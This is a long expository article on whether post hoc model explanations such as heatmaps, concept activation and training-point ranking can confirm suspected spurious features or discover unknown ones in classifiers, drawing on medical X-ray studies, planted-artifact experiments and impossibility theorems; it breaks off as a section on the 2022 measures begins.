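# Confirming suspected spurious features and discovering unknown ones with model explanations

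## Checking a suspected feature and finding an unknown one

A classifier is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as X-rays into grades of a disease or sentences into friendly and hostile ones. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that no specialist would accept as a reason. Model explanations are techniques for finding out which patterns a trained model relies on. People use them both to check for a fault they already suspect and to find faults nobody suspected, but a technique that works well for checking may be poor at finding unknown faults.

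*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who trains models to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She is given a finished model that is about to go into use at a hospital, and she does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If a colleague had mentioned the tag, she would know what to check. Without that hint, the fault could lie anywhere, including the bone, the exposure, the edge of the picture or the lettering.

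### Why good test results can hide the fault

The tag is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. It may correlate with arthritis in one hospital's files, but it has no bearing on the condition of a patient's knee. Software cannot judge this from the data alone. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the judgement ultimately requires someone who knows the field.

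A model that uses a spurious feature has learned a shortcut, but the feature's presence in the data does not show that the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not, but a model trained on MNLI may not rely on the word. To find out, they removed candidate features from the sentences while keeping their meaning and measured whether the predictions changed. By that test, the language model BERT depended on nine of ten features, and RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, depended on six.

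A model that relies on a shortcut often does very well in testing, because developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, which then contain the same flaw. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer went with shape. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more test pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule the network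 was using.

A problem like the hospital tag had already occurred in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the images from those two sources by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks trained to identify the hospital were correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

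Those figures are consistent with the network using a shortcut, but they don't prove it, because hospitals differ in many ways. So the team also assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The network performed consistently in Indiana when the rates were equal. When they differed tenfold, it scored higher on internal test data, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

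Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the data for choosing between models and the data for the final test often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so average accuracy stays high until deployment. They also rightly complain that researchers study the same problem under half a dozen names and seldom cite one another. One of those names is the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

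The engineer would at least learn from another hospital's data that something is wrong, but not what it is, and she may not have such data.

### Three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of post hoc explanations, which are computed from a model after it has been trained. The output class that a spurious feature is correlated with in training is called the aligned class. In their knee experiments, this was grade 2 on a five-step scale of arthritis.

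Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as each pixel, by how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over the picture, the scores form a heatmap. Suppose the engineer makes a heatmap for grade 2 from an X-ray that carries the tag. If the method works as hoped, a bright patch covers the tag, and a person who sees it may wonder why lettering matters to a diagnosis. The heatmap of an X-ray without the tag has no such patch, so the engineer would have to notice something odd about the rest of the picture.

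Concept activation tests concepts that the user supplies. In the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects example images that share a concept, and the method returns a score for how sensitive a given output class is to that concept. For the knee model, the result would look like a bar chart with one bar for each concept, and the chart for grade 2 would have a tall bar for "hospital tag". That bar would appear only if the engineer had thought to collect images with tags. In a parallel task, judging the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, the researchers' ordinary concepts were the regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. An engineer who supplied only such concepts would get a chart with no bar for the tag.

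Instead of scoring parts of a picture, training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's result for a given input, roughly those whose removal before retraining would change the result most. Given a knee X-ray with a tag, the engineer would see a row of other knee X-rays. If nearly all of them also had the tag, she could suspect that the tag was why they influenced the result. She would still have to start from a tagged X-ray and pay attention to the lettering, even though the X-rays might also share a grade of arthritis, which would make the list look reasonable.

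### What the user knows beforehand

Confirmation means using an explanation to check whether a model relies on a feature the user already suspects, while discovery means using one to find a spurious feature the user had not thought of. The software can be the same for both. But with all three kinds of explanation, users' suspicions affect which X-rays they open, which class they ask about, and which concepts they collect examples for. A user who suspects the tag can make all these choices at once, but one who doesn't may make each of them sensibly and still miss it.

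Discovery also takes longer, because the engineer has to notice a pattern, name it, and judge whether it should affect the diagnosis. She then has a suspicion, which she still has to confirm.

Many real situations fall between these two cases, such as when a user has only a vague suspicion. Someone who saw the pneumonia model's performance drop from 0.931 to 0.815 would know that something was wrong but have no specific feature to test, which is nearly as hard as having no suspicion at all.

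A checklist of known shortcuts helps more. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, gathers documented cases: chest drains that served as a proxy for a collapsed lung, scanner identity that predicted hip fractures, and demographic attributes recoverable from a model's internal representation of an X-ray. An engineer who checks a model for each listed shortcut is confirming suspected features, but still has to discover any that the list omits. Experiments that tell participants about "potential" spurious features put them in much the same position.

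A user may also know what kind of fault to look for but not its exact form. Models are known to pick up marks that differ between institutions, so an engineer might look for signs of the hospital. When Zech and colleagues mapped which regions of a chest X-ray indicated the hospital, the labels for the left and right side of the body were particularly influential, but many other regions contributed as well. An engineer who searched only for lettering would have found part of the answer and could easily have mistaken it for the whole.

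Engineers cannot expect to list in advance everything a model might use, because some cues are ones no sensible list would include. In a study led by Dartmouth Health, researchers trained models on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis project to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. Knees contain no medical evidence about either, but the models predicted both with surprising accuracy by exploiting subtle patterns in the data.

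### Demonstrations and experiments that disagree

Published work gives opposite impressions of how well explanations reveal spurious features. Some of it shows them succeeding. Delzer and Bender write that audits with explanations have repeatedly exposed faults in highly accurate models. They cite the standard examples, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A reader of such cases could conclude that an engineer only needs to look at a few heatmaps.

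Experiments with people are much less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heatmaps put weight on them. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. With two types of heatmap, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal one. With a third type, it was 3 for both. Most participants reported that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but they still did not firmly reject the model that relied on backgrounds.

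Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2022 that prior knowledge explains much of the contradiction, because the successes often involved features that somebody already suspected, and explanations are less effective when the feature is unexpected. This is plausible but needs testing, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for unknown spurious features too. Published successes, however many there are, also can't establish a success rate, because people rarely report looking at heatmaps and noticing nothing.

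### Why experimenters plant the fault

Neither claim is easy to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain which features it relies on. If the engineer reports that the model relies on the tag, she may be right, or the heatmap may have highlighted a tag that the model ignores. If she reports nothing, the model may be sound, or she may have missed the fault.

Researchers therefore add a spurious feature to the training data themselves, so that they know what the model relies on. Such a feature is called a planted artifact. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age class and trained a model on the altered set. They did the same with a pattern of stripes and with a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are visible artifacts, which are distinct marks at a definite place in the image. The blur is a distributed signal,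 a cue that is spread over many pixels and is much harder to point to.

A model may not learn to use a planted artifact. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports tests with five planted correlations in sound recordings, and the models learned only four of them as shortcuts. Experimenters therefore need a direct test that does not depend on any explanation. In the 2022 study, experimenters added the artifact to images that lacked it and that the model had not put in the aligned class, then counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, the model counted as a spurious model, meaning one shown by direct test to rely on a planted artifact. For a clean model, the share had to stay below 10% for every artifact tested and every class.

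Clean models matter as much as spurious ones because false alarms, in which a person or a measure judges a clean model to rely on a spurious feature, can only be found by testing clean models. A method that highlighted every tag it came across would look perfect on spurious models but would be useless, since it would flag clean models too. The audio study tested both kinds of model. Its method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts, described the fourth too loosely, and raised no false alarms on the models without a shortcut.

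Experimenters choose which artifact to plant, so the results cover only the sorts of cue they think of, and a model counts as clean only with respect to the artifacts they tested. A pasted tag is also much neater than whatever identified the beer drinkers. But planting allows a fair comparison between confirmation and discovery. Researchers can give the same spurious model and the same explanations to two groups of people, tell one group about the tag, and leave the other blinded, meaning not told which spurious features might be present. If they assign people to the groups at random, they can attribute a large difference between the groups' verdicts to what the participants knew.

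## What each kind of explanation requires and what it cannot show

Theory gives good reason to expect the two groups to differ. The formulas behind the three kinds of explanation show what goes wrong when a user picks the image, class or concept without knowing about the feature.

### Feature attribution

Suppose a classifier gives each class k a score fₖ(x) for an image x, whose pixels are x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest attribution method, the input gradient, rates pixel j by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes very slightly:

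input gradient at pixel j = | ∂fₖ(x) / ∂xⱼ |

The formula contains one image and one class, and the user picks both. If the engineer opens an X-ray without the hospital tag, the ratings in the empty corner measure the effect of slightly brightening a few blank pixels, which can differ greatly from the effect of adding a whole tag. If she opens a tagged X-ray but asks about grade 4, the ratings are derivatives of a score that may barely depend on the tag, since the tag goes with grade 2.

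Even with the right image and class, a small gradient does not show that the model ignores the tag. The tag may make the model so certain of grade 2 that fading the lettering a little changes nothing. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image, the baseline b, to the actual image:

integrated gradient at pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂fₖ(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xⱼ dα

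As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from the baseline. The integral averages the gradient over all the stages, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

The user must also choose a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues used an all-black image in their 2022 experiments, which is a common choice. With that baseline, a black pixel has xⱼ − bⱼ = 0, so its score is zero however the model uses it. The pixels of a shortcut that is entirely black, such as a dark border, would therefore all score zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average of the data, a sample of training examples and a blurred copy of the image. They argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices and that researchers should report them. This advice is sensible,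 but it does not help someone choose a baseline for a feature she has not thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (they used 50), and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Both can produce cleaner pictures, but the user still has to pick the image and the class.

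### Concept activation

A neural network turns an image into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. To represent a concept in TCAV, the user collects images that show it and images that do not, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the numbers from one layer. The weights of that classifier form a vector v, which points towards the concept. For an image x, with h(x) standing for the numbers in that layer, the sensitivity of class k is:

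TCAV sensitivity = ∇fₖ(h(x)) · v

A positive result means that shifting an image's activations slightly towards the concept raises the network's score for the class. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive result.

Each concept is scored separately, and the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so nothing in the engineer's chart shows that the tag is missing.

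She could test many guesses, but each takes work. For their bone-age model, Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept, had a radiologist mark the clinical regions, and trained the linear classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. The example images also have to isolate the concept. If all the tagged examples come from one scanner, the vector may represent that scanner's contrast as well as the lettering.

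### Training point ranking

The usual way of ranking training examples is the influence function. For a training example z and a test image x, it is:

influence of z on x = −∇ℓ(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇ℓ(z), which describes how the loss on z changes with the parameters. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters that would follow if z counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(x) then gives the resulting change in the loss on x.

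The calculation requires a lot of computing and can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model to imitate each network and computed influence on that model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the original network. The resulting rankings describe the original network only to the extent that the simpler model matches it.

The formula does not refer to parts of an image, and if x has no tag, there is no particular reason to expect the tagged training images to rank highest.

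### The odds of coming across the tag

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of image matters. Suppose 2% of the X-rays carry the tag, the model relies on it, and the engineer notices it in 30% of the heatmaps of tagged X-rays. The probability that she notices it in the heatmap of a random X-ray is then 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. If she checks fifty random heatmaps, the probability that she notices it at least once is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%. More than a third of such searches would include no tagged X-rays.

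If she suspects the tag, she can pick fifty tagged X-rays, and her probability of noticing the fault is then 1 − 0.7⁵⁰, or almost 1. For a 95% chance, she needs nine tagged X-rays or about 500 random ones.

These figures apply if she asks about grade 2 every time. If she instead picks one of the five grades at random for each heatmap, and the tag stands out only for grade 2, her chance with fifty random X-rays falls to about 6%.

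The calculation also treats each heatmap as an independent chance to notice the lettering, which probably overstates the engineer's chances. If she dismisses the lettering as a quirk the first time, she may well dismiss it again, so even fifty tagged X-rays may not be enough. If she could not recognise the feature in any heatmap, the 30% becomes zero and no number of heatmaps will help.

### Why a heatmap shows where but not what

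A heatmap has one number for each pixel, which shows where something mattered but not which property of that location mattered. A bright patch on the heatmap at the edge of a bone could reflect the bone's shape, its texture or the exposure of the X-ray. This is a minor problem for a text tag in the corner of an image, where there is little else, but a serious one for brightness, noise or blur, which share their location with everything else in the picture.

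A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes images with a watermark along the top edge in one class and along the bottom edge in the other. A model could assign an image to the second class because its top edge has no watermark. A correct heatmap would highlight the empty top edge, and a viewer who didn't know about the watermarks would probably mistake the highlighting for noise.

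The difficulty is clearest in a model that does nothing except measure mean brightness. Let the image be 224 by 224 pixels, each running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₁₇₆) / 50,176

The gradient is 1/50,176 at each of the 50,176 pixels, so the heatmap is the same uniform grey for every image. This heatmap is correct, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a software error.

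Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives pixel j a score of xⱼ/50,176, so the heatmap is a faint copy of the image. Display software often stretches the scores to full contrast, which makes the copy easy to see. In a hand X-ray, the bones are bright and the background is dark, so the heatmap highlights the bones. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the model uses the bones, as a good bone-age model should.

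The arithmetic is correct, since a bright pixel adds more to the mean than a dark one. But shuffling all the pixels at random would leave the model's score unchanged, so the bones affect the score only through their brightness.

The same model appears to use the bones, the background or the outlines, depending on the baseline. With a white baseline, the score is (xⱼ − 1)/50,176, which is largest in magnitude for dark pixels, so the background stands out. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, mostly outlines remain, because blurring changes pixels most near edges.

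Changing the method may not help either. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) studied attribution methods with three standard properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each. They proved that for smooth models, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the difference between image and baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how far the model is from linear. The brightness model is linear, so the remainder is zero and every such method returns the same copy of the image.

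Trained networks are not linear, so the explanation for a network that relies on brightness need not be an exact copy of the input. But Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite earlier work in which common methods, including integrated gradients, behaved much like gradient times input on deep networks too.

Heatmaps of distributed signals are hard to evaluate, even for researchers who know the right answer. Zhou and colleagues score a heatmap by the share of its total that falls inside the region an artifact changed. If the artifact changes the whole image, every heatmap scores 100%, including a random one. Unsurprisingly, heatmaps in planted-artifact tests have done better with tags than with blur.

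### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of formulas, there is no general guarantee that a better formula will solve the problem.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over the baseline. A method is linear, in the theorem's sense, if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, concept activation or training point ranking.

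Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. She sees the attribution for an image x and has to decide whether the output depends on feature j, which might be a pixel in a watermark. Either the output stays the same when the feature moves by up to δ from its present value, or it changes by at least ε. Specificity is her chance of being right when there is no dependence, and sensitivity is her chance of being right when there is. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores:

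specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline meets the second condition for any pixel that is not nearly black. The proof also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near x and follow a simple piecewise linear form elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

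With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b), so it depends on the output at only two points and does not constrain how the output changes around x. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a tag, with a present value of 0.8 and a baseline of 0, and the user asks about changes between 0.7 and 0.9. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Its attribution is 1, even though the output is constant between 0.7 and 0.9. Model B's output falls from 0 to −1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.7, then climbs, passing 0 at a brightness of 0.8 and reaching 1 at 0.9. Its attribution is 0, even though the output rises by 2 over the range the user asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can build such models for any local behaviour and any attribution value, with one feature or many.

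### How much the theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their worst-case result does not rest only on models nobody would train. First, they studied a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At the point they examined, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for the model's local behaviour between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

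The image results have limited bearing on the hospital tag. The test treated each pixel as a feature and checked whether changing it by up to 10% of its range moved the output more than changing most other pixels did. People who read a heatmap look at patches of hundreds of pixels, and a patch can stand out reliably even when each pixel's score is nearly uninformative.

The theorem is also about what happens when the tag fades slightly, while the engineer cares more about what happens when it disappears. In the single-feature example, the attribution measures that effect exactly, because it equals the difference between the output with the tag present and the output at the baseline. With a black baseline, the theorem does not cover that comparison.

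This agreement can fail when features interact. Suppose a model assigns grade 2 to any X-ray with either a hospital tag or a side marker, and one X-ray has both. Relative to a baseline with neither, SHAP splits the credit equally between the tag and the marker, but removing only the tag does not change the grade. The tag's score would still help someone find the fault, but it would not predict the effect of removing the tag.

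The theorem shows that users cannot rely on complete and linear attributions without further knowledge of the model, which they usually lack. It does not show that heatmaps of real models are worthless.

### Theoretical work since 2025

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient correctly detects local dependence if the changes in question are small enough. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) showed that this may reveal little about the rest of the model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions that could have produced the prediction to a set that is strictly less able to fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can bend arbitrarily fast just beyond that point.

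The gradient becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's gradients are limited in size and change gradually. For models with gradients of limited size, it is also enough to guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same within a stated distance of the input. These proofs concern tabular data. Günther and colleagues leave image classification to future work and note that integrated gradients might behave differently, so the results are a reason for caution about heatmaps but don't prove them uninformative.

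As a practical remedy, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that each explanation come with a statement of where it holds and how to read it. One card includes advice for a rejected loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, with a note that the advice holds only if she does not open a checking account. A similar card for an X-ray model could stop the engineer from reading too much into a heatmap, but it would not prompt her to open a tagged X-ray.

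Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue instead that the standard requirements, including completeness, are too restrictive. They keep only the rule about sums of models and build attributions from very simple functions. The theorem doesn't apply to a method without completeness, but dropping completeness does not by itself guarantee that a user can detect anything. In its simplest form, their approach scores a feature by averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. For the brightness model, this gives a constant plus xⱼ/50,176, which is again the copy of the image.

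A spurious feature will often be correlated with the genuine signs of a disease, since both predict the label. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if the features form one correlated group, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* instead scores groups of features together. This could work for a tag, whose pixels belong together, but for overall brightness the natural group is the entire image, and the engineer would learn nothing from a single score for it.

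### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To find out whether it changes by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, the user can try n random values of that feature. In the simplest version of the problem, this never raises a false alarm, and:

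sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92% for a single pixel. For ten watermark pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a blind search of this kind is infeasible over an area the size of a hospital tag.

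An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto X-rays that lack it and check whether the model's predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify their spurious models. The same approach works for signals spread across the whole image. Brightening every X-ray by 10% would expose the brightness model, even though its heatmaps looked reasonable. Zhou and colleagues accept that such pairs of images are enough when the artifact is known, and they see attribution as a way to find artifacts that nobody can anticipate. If they are right, explanations matter most for discovering unknown artifacts, where users have the least guidance on how to use them.

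The engineer can do some direct testing without suspecting a particular feature. They could black out each 16 by 16 pixel square of an X-ray in turn and record how far the score drops, which takes 196 runs per image. Bilodeau and colleagues list several more refined methods like this that often outperform SHAP and integrated gradients in practice, though mathematicians have not yet established when they are reliable. A search by squares could find the tag if the X-ray has one. For the brightness model, the search would again return the image, in coarse squares.

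## Tests with planted artifacts and no human users

The theorems describe how explanations can fail for some possible model. To find out how explanations fail for trained networks, researchers plant an artifact, compute the explanations and score them against the known answer. Nobody has to read the explanations, so one team can score thousands of them. Most of these tests measure confirmation, because whoever computes the score knows where the artifact is, and only a few try to imitate a user who doesn't.

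### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

One part of the 2020 experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo used no participants. Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps of 190 pictures with 15 attribution methods. They compared each heatmap with a mask showing what a correct heatmap should look like. Their strict mask gave weight only to the background.

They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score of how alike two pictures look. It compares pictures x and y in small windows and averages the results. In each window:

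SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Random heatmaps scored about 0.000003 against the real ones.

Against the strict mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues also used a relaxed mask, against which every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. One of the two SmoothGrad variants had the highest score.

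The way the relaxed mask was built explains the jump. The mask is the method's own heatmap of the empty background, with the shape of the animal blacked out, so the score measures how little the heatmap of the background changes when an animal is added. A method that merely traced edges would trace the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, and it would score well whatever the network used. The range of 0.78 to 0.98 is evidence that the heatmaps were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were right.

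The strict mask has a different weakness, which is that it can give a correct heatmap a low score. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together, so a heatmap that highlighted the dog could have been correct. Cutting the dog out of the image doesn't reliably show whether the network uses it either, since the hole still has the outline of a dog.

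*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth" in such tests: the relationships a model should have learned, and the features that actually influence its predictions. Only the second can show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues had good evidence that the background influenced their network, but they lacked good evidence that the animals did not.

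He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, repeated the design and added the missing check. They put airplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms, and their network reached 97% accuracy on these pictures. It scored 90% on backgrounds alone and 58% on objects alone, where guessing would give 50%. The network clearly relied more on the background, but it also made some use of the objects.

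Their SSIM scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.70 against the strict mask in 2020, the best of the methods tested, but 0.25 in 2023. A method that combines it with squared SmoothGrad scored 0.81 in 2023, although squared SmoothGrad alone had scored 0.06 in 2020. The networks, the images and one of the methods differed, but such a large reversal suggests that a method's rank depends heavily on details of the set-up. One such table is therefore not enough to choose a method for an X-ray model.

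He and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps highlight an artifact more as a model relies on it more. They trained a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner, saved it at several stages, and recorded how much of the square the top tenth of the heatmap's pixels covered. In one example, the plain gradient's coverage rose almost exactly in step with the network's response (correlation 0.98). They then tested the finished network while pasting more and more of the square into the input. This time the gradient's coverage tended to fall as the network's response rose (−0.88), while the coverage of integrated gradients tended to rise with it (0.95). This would be expected if the gradient fades once the network is certain of its answer. A plain gradient can therefore pass one planted-artifact test and fail another with the same square.

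They had turned to planted squares because a more common test proved unreliable. That test deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. On two of their three image collections, deleting random pixels lowered the output more than deleting the pixels ranked highest by most of the heatmaps. In one of those collections, a detector flagged 64% of the altered pictures as unlike the training data, compared with 10% of the originals, so the output probably fell more because the pictures were damaged than because important pixels were missing.

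### Making the artifact the only useful feature

Zhou and colleagues devised a way to make sure that a network uses the artifact. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained networks to tell two similar species apart. Before training, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that doesn't use the artifact then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the labels are unrelated to the birds, so the limit is 50%.

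They then altered every picture with the positive label. An accurate network must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the pictures predicts the labels. Of 100 networks, 70 scored above 95%. With 200 test pictures, the chance of scoring 95% or more by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

They used five alterations:

- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a fixed rectangle
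- blur outside a certain radius
- a darker centre
- a colour shift in a vertical stripe
- random noise in a vertical stripe

The watermark is a visible artifact. The other four are closer to distributed signals, although each has a definite region.

Their measure is the share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the region the alteration could affect. A correct heatmap should come close to 100% here, since nothing outside the region could have helped the network. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random heatmap would put 40%. SHAP's scores per pixel were thus about 3.3 times as high inside the region as outside, a difference a viewer might well notice. But almost a third of the total still fell on pixels that had no bearing on the label.

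That average also combines very different results for different alterations. Only SHAP on watermarks behaved as it should throughout. Its share rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training and was higher for larger lettering. For other combinations, the trend was weak or absent. Even for watermarks, most methods did better on pictures that had one than on those that didn't, although the network used the absence of a watermark to classify the latter.

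The better result for larger lettering has limited practical value, because people need less help finding conspicuous artifacts. Zhou and colleagues make this point, and it applies directly to discovering unknown spurious features.

They also varied r, so that the birds regained some of their value and the right answer was no longer 100%. To get an expected share, they used the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based. It credits the altered region with its average contribution to accuracy, once when added to nothing and once when added to the rest of the picture. Let p be the network's accuracy. Without any features it would score 0.5, with the birds alone at most r, and with the alteration p. The region's share of the credit is then at least:

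(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect network this is 1.5 − r, so with r = 0.8, at least 70% of the credit should go to the altered region. Across 120 networks, the share of credit SHAP assigned to that region fell as r rose for watermarks, as the formula implies, but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP is designed to approximate this quantity.

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, assigned the labels at random, and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network had to rely on the articles to predict the labels, and it classified more than 97% of reviews correctly. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, and people often read such weights as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of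 the words. Someone who looked at the most heavily weighted words would have had almost no chance of guessing the rule.

Another kind of network, which first selects a few words and then classifies the review from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all the words it selected were articles. In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review were correlated with the label. Some of the networks then also selected articles from the other half, which a reader could easily mistake for part of the rule.

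Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train one that must use a known feature and check whether their explanation method highlights it. This test takes few resources and would rule out methods that fail even when the answer is known, but only for the kinds of feature that developers think to plant.

### The models and measures of 2022

All the tests so far check whether an explanation points to a known artifact. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added measures for a user who doesn't know about the artifact. They used 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands in five age classes, 5,778 of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted the tag, the stripes or the blurred background in one class of each collection (pre-puberty for the hands). For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starts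 and averaged the results.

The spurious score is the share of images that switch to the aligned class in the study's direct test. Spurious models score above 0.85 and clean ones below 0.1, so the study compares heavy reliance with almost none and omits intermediate cases. A model that uses a tag only when the bones are hard to read would probably score between these values, and its heatmaps would presumably be harder to interpret than those of the spurious models.

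The four measures are easiest to follow with a single hand X-ray. The example uses two copies of it, one without the tag and one with it, and two networks, one spurious and one clean.

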